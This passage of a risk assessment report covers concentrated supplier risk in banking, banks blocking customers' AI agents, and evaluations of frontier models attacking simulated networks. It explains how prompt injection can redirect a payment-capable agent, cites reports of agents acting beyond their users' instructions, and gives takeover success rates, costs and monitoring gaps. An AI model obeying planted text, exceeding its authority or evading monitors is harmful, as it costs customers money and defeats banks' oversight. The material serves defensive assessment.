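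In September 2026, IDScan, an American company that checks identity documents, confirmed a theft of customer data. Its clients, including car rental firms and cannabis shops, scan visitors' driving licences, and IDScan stores the scans in its cloud. An intruder who gained access to that cloud storage could therefore collect documents from many unrelated businesses in one place. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) reports that a criminal marketplace offered more than 153 million licence scans. The journalist Brian Krebs confirmed that the data was genuine by looking up himself and others who had agreed, though this could not verify the total.

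IDScan itself gave state authorities a far lower estimate, saying that the hackers took at least 13 to 15 million licences, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. The investigation was still under way, so that number may rise. The two counts may also measure different things, since a business can scan the same licence many times. An assessor should report both figures as a range and label the higher one as the seller's claim.

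Licence scans are more useful for opening accounts in other people's names than for taking over existing ones, so the theft matters for the supply of mule accounts and for the scenario of an uncontrolled AI. Clients may also learn of such a breach late. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, found that the company had instructed search engines not to list its notice.

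A shared supplier can expose logins too. In November 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into websites through Optimizely, a tool companies use to test versions of their web pages. Black Enterprise's *Bank Glitches And A Massive Cyberattack Put Americans’ Money And Personal Data* (2026) reports that 178 organisations used the technology, including the bank HSBC and the credit bureau Equifax. Researchers said the code tried to capture card details and browser cookies, the small files that can keep a customer logged in. A stolen cookie can sometimes work like a stolen access token. The count of 178 shows how widely the code could have reached, but nobody had established how many people it harmed, if any. Equifax said it had found no evidence that its systems were compromised.

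Breaches at several financial firms don't always have a common source. JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard all disclosed thefts of customer data from outside suppliers in the same week of November 2026, and one group claimed responsibility for all three. Gulf News' *Visa, Mastercard and JPMorgan customer data exposed in cyberattack* notes that it was unclear whether the data came through the same systems. Until someone establishes that, the assessor should not link all three firms to a single supplier.

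### One expected failure a year, in two different forms

The reason to care about shared suppliers is clearest with invented numbers. Suppose that there are 100 banks, and each has a 1% chance of compromise in any year. If the chances are independent, the expected number of compromised banks is

*100 × 0.01 = 1 a year*

Now suppose that all 100 banks depend completely on one supplier, which also has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. If the supplier is compromised, so is every bank. The expected number of compromised banks is still one a year, but in any given year there is a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all 100 are.

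If the banks are independent, about 37% of years pass without a compromise, and in most of the others one or two banks are compromised. The chance that ten or more are compromised in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If they share the supplier, no bank is compromised in 99 years out of 100 on average, and all 100 are compromised together in the remaining year. The chance of at least one such year in any decade is nearly 10%.

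Real banks are somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of banks, *p* the yearly chance for each and *r* the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of compromised banks (a measure of how widely it swings from year to year) is

*n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]*

If each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of being affected, the variance of the number affected is 0.99 when the correlation between banks is zero and 99 when it is one. A correlation of 0.1 makes the variance about eleven times as large as it would be for independent banks. Small overlaps in the services banks use therefore greatly increase the variance when there are many banks.

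Banks with separate suppliers can still be breached together. A hundred banks that run their own systems may use the same operating system and open-source components. If an attacker's AI finds a flaw in one of those components, the attacker can try it at all 100 banks faster than a human team could. AI may therefore make breaches at these banks more correlated, closer to what would happen if they shared a supplier.

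### Why banks use large suppliers anyway

The example assumed that the supplier was as easy to compromise as a single bank, but suppliers are often harder to compromise. A large firm can spread the cost of a security team over many clients, while a small bank may have only a few specialists. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports the European Central Bank's view that large providers can strengthen banks' resilience because they often have early or privileged access to the AI models that are best at cyber defence, and the expertise to use them.

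A shared supplier may have to be much less likely to fail than the banks it serves just to keep average losses the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 independent banks each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that each compromise costs £10 million. Their combined losses average £10 million a year. If they share a supplier, one failure can compromise all 100 on the same day. Customers then cannot turn to another bank and repair teams are overstretched, so the cost is £10 billion, compared with £1 billion for 100 separate compromises. With a 1% annual chance of failure, the supplier causes an average loss of £100 million a year. Its chance of failure would have to be 0.1%, a tenth of each bank's, for the average loss to match that of the independent banks.

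So if a joint failure is some number of times worse than separate failures, the supplier has to be that many times safer. People who think a joint failure would be only twice as bad should therefore usually welcome a large, competent supplier, while those who expect it to set off a general panic should want several suppliers, even if each is a little weaker. For example, dividing the 100 banks equally among four independent suppliers leaves the expected number of failures unchanged, but a typical bad year affects only 25 banks.

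According to European Central Bank figures reported by CNA, about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at third-party providers. Banks could not have avoided the rest by bringing every service in-house. But the figure counts every incident equally, regardless of how many banks it reached, and that reach is what matters here.

A bank's own systems can also be a shared point of failure. On 16 November 2026, a software bug in JPMorgan's internal hardware disrupted its services. The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack* reports that the bug also affected other banks. The largest banks therefore belong on the concentration map as suppliers as well as customers.

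### What the EU's supplier registers show and miss

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring financial firms to record which technology suppliers they depend on. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. The register lists each supplier, the business function it supports and how hard it would be to replace. For critical or important functions, it must also list the subcontractors that the service effectively relies on.

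Supervisors collect the registers and can combine them to see when hundreds of banks have named the same supplier, which a bank can't see from its own register. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities used the registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, including the largest cloud companies. These suppliers now come under direct EU oversight. In the invented map, the registers of Banks C and D should show that Cloud Y is the subcontractor behind Processor X.

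Even a perfect register would leave gaps for the present purpose, because it is a record of contracts:

- A bank that downloads an open-source component has no supplier to enter. The component may be inside a product that the register does list, but the entry won't show it.
- Customers choose their own e-mail providers, phone companies and AI agents. These can all provide a way into an account, and the bank has no contract with any of them. EU law also lets authorised aggregators reach customers' accounts without a contract with the bank.
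- Businesses outside finance do not file registers. Many of IDScan's clients were in this position, although the documents they collected could help someone open a bank account.

The register also ranks suppliers mainly by how much a firm would suffer if the service stopped, which suits the disruption scenario better than the theft scenario. A bank could reasonably mark a tool for testing web pages as unimportant, because hardly anyone would notice if it went down for a day. The Optimizely case shows that such a tool may still run code on pages that customers trust. An assessor who starts from a DORA register should add columns for the number of accounts behind each service and for whether the supplier can read data, move money or change credentials.

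### The Bank of England's warning in November 2026

Britain is outside DORA, but its authorities take a similar view. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption". It says advances in frontier AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and deepening the links between firms through shared technologies and providers. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

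The Bank's concern extends beyond the suppliers that the government may formally designate as critical. According to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also raised dependencies on common software components, telecoms, energy and the frontier AI companies themselves. UK Finance adds that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. If a supplier finds an intruder in one client's systems and shuts down all its services as a precaution, the theft may involve a few thousand accounts while millions of customers lose service. The map therefore needs to show, for each supplier, both how many accounts an intruder could use and how many would stop working if the supplier shut down.

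## Judging the access that customers and banks give to AI agents

Supplier registers leave out the AI agents that customers choose for themselves, and a bank may not notice when a customer gives an agent her password. In October 2026, several of the largest American financial firms said they were refusing access to such agents. These firms' statements and contracts are the best available evidence on the scenario in which many customers' agents fail at the same time.

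### The October 2026 episode

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in early September 2026. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, Muse can browse websites, fill in forms, negotiate and make purchases. Such an agent can also operate a bank's website if its user gives it her login. Later that month, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents were outpacing consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

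On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents, including Muse, from customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokeswoman told CNBC that the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials because it is not safe. On 14 October, Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, told analysts that his firm was blocking agents too (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Citi announced a similar policy on 16 October.

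On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, and that some agents seemed to be acting without their users' instructions.

The firms responded in different ways. The table draws on a legal update in the National Law Review, press reports and the banks' own terms.

| Firm | What it blocks | What it allows | Terms on agents | Basis |
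|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through open-banking providers | The customer authorises everything her agent does | Chief executive, spokeswoman and published terms |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents that log in for clients | Planned connections for balances and research, without payments | None reported | Chief executive |
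| Citi | Logins and transactions by outside agents | Limited read-only data through certain providers | The customer is responsible for agents she authorises | Company statement; press reports on the terms |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | No details reported | None reported | Unnamed sources |
| Bank of America | Some agent access to consumer deposits | Read-only data through authorised connectors | Rules on liability still in development | Press reports; chief executive on human approval |
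| Wells Fargo | No general block, but it may restrict particular tools | Agents, at the customer's own risk | Requests from an agent may count as the customer's own | Published summary of terms; legal update |

Much less is known about what the agents did. In the Axios report, only spokespeople for Chase and Morgan Stanley were on the record. Chase's spokesperson told customers not to give anyone their passwords, and Morgan Stanley's said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which does not rule out logins by agents that were not rogue. The other claims, including that agents had phoned call centres and acted independently, came from unnamed sources. Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes the claims about agents exceeding their instructions to Axios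 alone. According to Gulf News, neither the Axios nor the Reuters report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

Even if the unnamed sources are right, an agent showing "independent" behaviour may have misread a vague request, taken a sensible intermediate step that bank staff did not expect, or obeyed a command planted by a criminal. A bank sees only the requests that reach its systems, so it cannot tell from those what the customer asked the agent to do.

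The only public figure suggests that the activity was still small. Wurster said Schwab, which has $13.3 trillion in client assets, blocked agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. His count covers only the attempts that Schwab recognised, so it is a minimum.

### Telling an agent from its customer

A bank may be able to tell from technical clues that software is logging in. For example, if an agent runs on its developer's servers, thousands of customers may appear to log in from the same data centre. If the agent works inside the customer's browser, it uses her usual device and internet connection, so the bank has far fewer clues. The National Law Review points out that once the bank accepts the password, the agent has all her permissions and leaves no separate record of its actions. A code sent to her phone does not stop the agent if she passes the code on to it.

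An unnamed banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, but an unnamed bank executive told Axios that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. Both could be right, because detecting that an agent is making a transaction is easier than knowing what the customer wanted.

Blocking every login that looks automated would also shut out many people. Suppose a bank receives 10 million logins a day, 10,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agent logins but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The bank would flag 9,000 agent logins and 99,900 human logins, so about 11 of every 12 flagged logins would come from people. It could require another check for flagged logins, but an agent may be able to pass it with the customer's help.

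Some banks ask agents to identify themselves. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website, an agent must label its traffic and answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is human. But an agent that follows these rules is easier to block than one that hides. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Developers will have more reason to use such a signal if banks allow access to agents that send it.

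### How hostile text can redirect an agent

An AI agent can end up following a criminal's instructions even if its developers are honest and its user is careful. Its language model receives the user's request and the text of any web page it visits as one stream of text, and chooses its next action based on all of it. Developers train models to prioritize the user's request, but models can't reliably separate instructions from information. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can therefore try to give it instructions, which is called prompt injection.

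Suppose a customer asks her agent to find a cheaper electricity tariff. A criminal has added text to one of the pages it reads, claiming that new customers must first pay a deposit to a certain account. A person might find this suspicious, but the agent may treat it as part of the task. If the agent has her bank password, it may then make the payment without the criminal ever learning the password or contacting the bank.

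Developers have made these attacks less likely to succeed, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that they may never be eliminated completely. A sensible assessor will therefore assume that some will succeed, and ask what a misled agent could do next. Under a rule of thumb that Meta published in 2025, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. An agent that browses the web while logged in to a bank with the customer's password has all three.

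The danger grows with the number of people who use the same agent. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so text on a web page that misleads one copy may mislead many others. The attacker also doesn't have to find victims one by one, because their agents visit the page.

### Passwords, read-only tokens and limited payment tokens

How much harm a misled agent can do depends largely on the credential it holds.

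| | Shared password | Read-only token | Limited payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Nearly everything the customer can do online | See balances and transactions | Pay within limits on amount, payee and time |
| What the bank sees | Apparently the customer | A named service | A named service and the limits |
| How to end access | Change the password and remove any trusted devices | Cancel the token | Cancel the token or let it expire |
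| Likely worst result of a planted command | An emptied account, or new contact details that lock the customer out | Leaked financial information | A wrong payment within the limits |

Most of the banks in the October episode favour the read-only option, although a criminal who obtains the data can still use it to make a later fraud more convincing. Schwab plans to offer its connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking AI systems to outside data and tools. Schwab has to set and enforce the permissions, because MCP alone does not make a connection read-only.

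A limited payment token lets an agent make a payment without giving it access to the whole account. For example, a customer could give her agent a token to pay one named electricity company up to $150, once, before the end of the month. If the agent tries to send $2,000 to a stranger, the bank refuses because both the amount and the payee are outside the token's limits.

Several standards for this kind of payment appeared in 2025, mainly for shopping. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, supports tokens that work only with a particular seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds evidence of what the customer wanted, in the form of a digital "mandate" that she signs. The mandate covers a specific basket of goods or, if she will be absent when the agent buys, conditions such as a maximum price. Visa and Mastercard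 have their own schemes for recognising approved agents. Many of these purchases go through card networks, so they are easier to reverse than instant transfers made with a shared password.

The value of a limit is easy to estimate. Ignoring the bank's own payment limits and fraud checks, the most that misled agents could move is

*number of accounts × the lower of (money available in each account) and (limit remaining on each token)*

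In an invented example, 100,000 customers use the same agent and each has $4,000 available. If the agent holds their passwords, an attack could take up to $400 million. If it holds tokens limited to $200 each, the maximum is $20 million. An actual attack would probably take much less. If 2% of the agents read a hostile page and 5% of those follow its instructions, 100 customers lose a total of $400,000 with passwords or $20,000 with tokens.

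An agent that stays within its limits can still be misled into buying the wrong item from an approved shop or overpaying an approved company. The limits are also worthless if the agent can raise them or add a payee, so the bank or the token's issuer has to enforce them on a system that the agent cannot change.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve money leaving an account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that the bank is working on this with AI providers. Approval works best if the bank itself shows the customer the payee and the amount, because a planted command could make an agent misdescribe the payment in a request it writes. Customers who receive many requests may also stop reading them.

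### Who bears the loss

The banks' contracts place most of the risk on the customer. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) applies even if the agent misinterprets her instructions or exceeds the authority she gave it. The bank treats the agent's instructions as hers and accepts no duty to investigate whether they are valid. These terms were already in the version dated 18 March, nearly six months before Muse appeared, although press coverage linked them to the October dispute. The National Law Review reports that an updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, contains the same basic rule.

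Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced broadly similar terms starting 24 November 2026. That month, Citi and Ally Bank also warned customers about losses from agents' mistakes, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Dimon described the result as a "liability transfer" that customers should understand.

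A contract alone cannot settle who bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer, because US law does not let banks make consumers waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If someone makes an unauthorised transfer with a stolen login, the customer generally loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if she takes longer. Her losses can be unlimited if she fails to report transfers within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them.

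These caps may not help a customer who gave her password to an agent. The federal rule does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that the person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, this holds even when that person goes beyond what the customer allowed. The banks' terms may therefore do little more than repeat existing law when an agent makes an ordinary error.

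The law is less clear when the agent is software acting on text written by a criminal. The rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, or that she gave her login to the company behind it. The customer could answer that the criminal started the payment and that she gave him nothing. US regulators have treated transfers as unauthorised when a criminal tricks a customer into revealing her login, but tricking her agent is a different act. A banking source told Reuters that access isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared her details voluntarily. According to the National Law Review, regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

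Bank terms can acknowledge these limits. An earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers solely responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, "unless prohibited by applicable law". Chase refuses to check an agent's authority, but it must still investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer. Business customers have less protection, because the federal caps cover only consumers. State law generally lets a bank treat a payment as the business's own if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to.

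In the European Union, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer whose login was misused may have to cover up to €50 of the loss (£35 in Britain), or all of it if she was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent was gross negligence, but that would probably depend on the facts, including any warnings she had received. If she uses a licensed payment service instead, the bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the service if it was at fault. EU rules also generally require the authentication code for an online payment to match a particular amount and payee, which makes a password alone less useful.

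Since October 2024, banks in Britain have also had to reimburse eligible consumers up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into sending money through Faster Payments. This scheme would not cover an agent's own mistake, because that is not fraud. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because the criminal deceives the agent and the customer may know nothing about the payment.

The agent's provider may also pay for losses. Meta offers Muse users free cover for purchases of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews. That may be enough for a bad online order but not for an emptied savings account. An assessor should ask whether a provider could afford thousands of claims caused by the same fault.

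### Whether the blocks also protect banks from competition

Banks have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest, which could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in the National Law Review. Banks are also developing rival services. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, which would move customers' spare cash automatically, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley.

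Banks can also earn revenue by controlling access to data. JPMorgan's renewed agreement with the data network Akoya (2025) included an updated pricing structure. A 2024 federal open-banking rule would have required banks to share customers' data for free, but a court blocked its enforcement and regulators are reconsidering the ban on fees. If agents have to use approved connections, banks may eventually be able to charge for access that agents get for free when customers share their passwords.

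The safety concerns can be valid despite these incentives. A shared password does give an agent too much power, and the banks still let customers send data to outside services. Wells Fargo is weak evidence for the competition argument. Its chief executive called fears of an AI-driven loss of deposits "completely overdone", and the bank chose contract terms over a general block. But that is only one bank, and it reserved the right to block agents later.

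The banks' behavior once safer methods are available is a better test of whether security is the main reason for the blocks. If it is, an outside agent with a limited payment token should get the same access as a bank's own agent that passes the same checks. Bank of America is at least discussing liability with agent developers, while JPMorgan has given no date for direct access. If banks refuse access indefinitely, customers who want these services may turn to agents that are harder to detect, which would leave the banks with less control than they have now.

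### Agents that work inside banks

Banks also give AI agents access to their own systems, where a mistake could affect many customers at once. BNY, a large American bank that holds assets and processes payments for other institutions, is an early example. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described two types of agent that BNY was using in mid-2025. One looked for weaknesses in the bank's software, wrote code to fix them and asked a human manager for approval. The other validated payment instructions. Some of these "digital employees" had company logins, but BNY restricted their access to information. JPMorgan was deciding case by case how much access to give its agents.

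Banks have since begun using agents for more ordinary work. Wells Fargo is giving agents to staff in call centres, corporate banking and internal operations, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Deploys AI Agents Business-Wide*. The number of agents at a bank is a poor measure of risk, because an agent that only searches documents is much less dangerous than one that can change software or release payments.

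A bank can avoid the shared-password problem by giving an internal agent its own identity. The bank can then set narrow permissions and keep a separate record of what the agent does. Prompt injection remains possible because internal agents read outside material. For example, an agent that checks payment instructions may read a reference or an attached invoice that a criminal wrote. The bank should therefore require another control between that agent and the release of the money.

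Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent proposes 400 software fixes a day and one manager has eight hours to review them. That leaves 72 seconds for each, which is too little to understand a complicated change. An assessor should ask how many proposals the manager rejects, and whether anyone has planted faulty ones to see if the manager notices.

By June 2026, American regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They have issued few firm instructions. Stanley wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical because the technology was changing fast.

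By October, the questions had become more specific. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes inquiries by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. According to unnamed sources, the agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can trace each decision afterwards. The agencies also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, how staff can shut it down, and about Chinese-developed models and the use of agents in cyber defence. All three agencies declined to comment.

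These are sensible questions, but the agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what answers would be acceptable. The FDIC has also asked the public how to change its technology examinations, and named AI agents as one of the developments that prompted the review, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Reuters described the October questions as being about agents that banks use themselves, so the answers would not show a regulator how many customers have given their passwords to the same outside agent.

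### Questions to ask about any agent

An assessor can put the same questions to a customer's shopping agent and to a bank's payment checker:

- Whose credential does the agent use? If it logs in as a customer or an employee, the bank may be unable to separate its actions from theirs.
- How much could it move, and how many records could it change, before someone stopped it? The answer should cover every copy of the agent, and name the system that enforces the limits.
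- Does it read text from strangers while it has access to money? If so, the assessor should see the results of prompt-injection tests on the current version, because a change of model can make old results useless.
- Which actions need a person's approval, and who writes the description that the person sees?
- How long does it take to cut the agent off? The customer, the bank and the provider may each have a switch. Someone should have timed them, including at a weekend, and checked that payments already waiting in a queue stop too.
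- How many other accounts and banks depend on the same agent or the same underlying model?
- Who pays for an honest mistake, and who pays if a criminal redirects the agent? A promise of compensation should come with evidence that the company could meet thousands of claims in the same week.
- What happens to essential payments if the agent has to stop? A household that relies on it for rent, or a bank that relies on it to check transfers, needs another way to do the work.

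## Judging whether an AI could break into financial systems

Customers and banks chose to give those agents access. A criminal, a hostile state or an AI acting on its own would have to take it. The evidence that AI models can do this comes from simulated attacks, where testers control every detail, and from real intrusions, where investigators often can't tell how much of the work an AI did. By December 2026, the best models could take over a fairly well-secured company network in simulation without human help, but the simulated companies were not banks and nobody was watching for intruders.

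### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, including surveying the network, stealing credentials from a browser, and gaining higher privileges. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes, in each attempt.

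A long chain is much harder than any single step in it. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step is equally hard and the model gets one try at each. The chance of a full takeover is then

*(chance of completing one step)³²*

A model that completes each step 95% of the time would take over the network in 19% of attempts. At 98.4% per step, it would succeed in about 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation doesn't measure their skill, but it does show how a small gain in reliability at each step can make a model finish far more often.

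According to the ESRB, models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 of the 32 steps (34%) on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish all 32. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished twice as often and also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control systems. The table also includes results from Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI introduced later in the year.

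| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No full takeover; 16 steps on average | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | Not reported | Not solved |
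| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The first solution of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress.

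AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased nearly sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The test suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI could not tell whether the pace had changed permanently.

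### A better-defended network

The designers of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses in sequence, so a route to the end exists. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

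AISI's hardened cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have their own directory of users and permissions. The AI models began on a machine with network access but no login, and were given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

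A setup error made the task easier. The models started with more access to internal systems than the designers intended, according to AISI, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The perfect scores therefore apply to an intruder who already has some access to the network. AISI plans to test later versions of the range from both outside and inside the network.

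The simulated networks differ from a large bank's in several other ways.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than intended | Usually outside |
| Route to the target | Planted | None planted | May or may not exist |
| Automated protection on computers | No | Yes | Yes |
| People watching for intruders | No | No | Usually, day and night |
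| Effect of setting off an alarm | None | No response team | Staff may cut the intruder off |
| Cloud services, old systems and real users | No | No | Yes |
| Approval of large payments | Not simulated | Not simulated | Separate controls, often with a second person |

Some of these differences make a real attack easier. Real employees fall for deceptive e-mails, and old systems may have flaws that nobody can fix. Zero Energy, however, lacked the latest software fixes and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, which did not work well in the simulation.

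The lack of human defenders is probably the most important difference for a large bank. In a separate exercise, AISI ran AI agents against a test copy of its own systems, with the same monitoring as the real ones. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts at the same action. An assessor should ask a bank whether it has run a similar exercise and how long its staff took to notice, because having a monitoring product is weak evidence that it would catch an AI.

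Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is cautious about the Zero Energy results. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says they do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A small bank with ageing software and nobody on duty at night is more like the simulation than a large bank is.

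Models have had more mixed results in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation in which models looked for unknown flaws in such systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the tasks labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to what an AI finds difficult. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model with a perfect score on one network could break into any other.

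Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra met this standard. In September, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have protections against use in cyberattacks, and OpenAI can monitor its customers. An attacker could avoid both by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. According to Haigh, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones. He expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of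 date.

### What a successful attack costs

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin published by the BIS, estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. On Mythos Preview, that would cost between $5,000 and $10,000. Some attempts fail, so the average cost of a success is higher:

*cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success*

If an AI succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos did in AISI's first test, each success costs about $17,000 to $33,000 on average. If it succeeds in 6 of 10, the average is about $8,000 to $17,000. An unlucky attacker could spend more. At a 30% chance per attempt, an attacker would need nine attempts, costing $45,000 to $90,000, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The success rate is also uncertain because there were so few tests. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate between 7% and 65%, which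 would put the average cost per success between about $8,000 and $150,000.

Other frontier models cost about a fifth as much as Mythos, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a success with it would cost roughly $3,300 to $6,700. The cheapest models cost $50 to $100 per attempt, but such a model would need to succeed at least 0.3% of the time to be cheaper per success than the first version of Mythos. If it can't do one of the necessary steps, more attempts won't help.

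The newest figures are far lower, with a median cost on Zero Energy of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No completed run failed, so these are also the costs per success. Most of the gap comes from the price of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, whereas the BIS estimate for Mythos assumes $50 to $100 per million. The figures therefore don't show that attacks became a hundred times cheaper in a few months. Models differ in price, and AI companies often charge less for text that a model has already processed, which may explain part of the difference.

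These costs cover only the computing, and only the part of an attack that the range simulates. In an invented example, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a bank's network, then a 10% chance of avoiding detection, then a 25% chance of turning administrative control into a payment that goes through. Even if the takeover in between always works, the chance of a successful theft is

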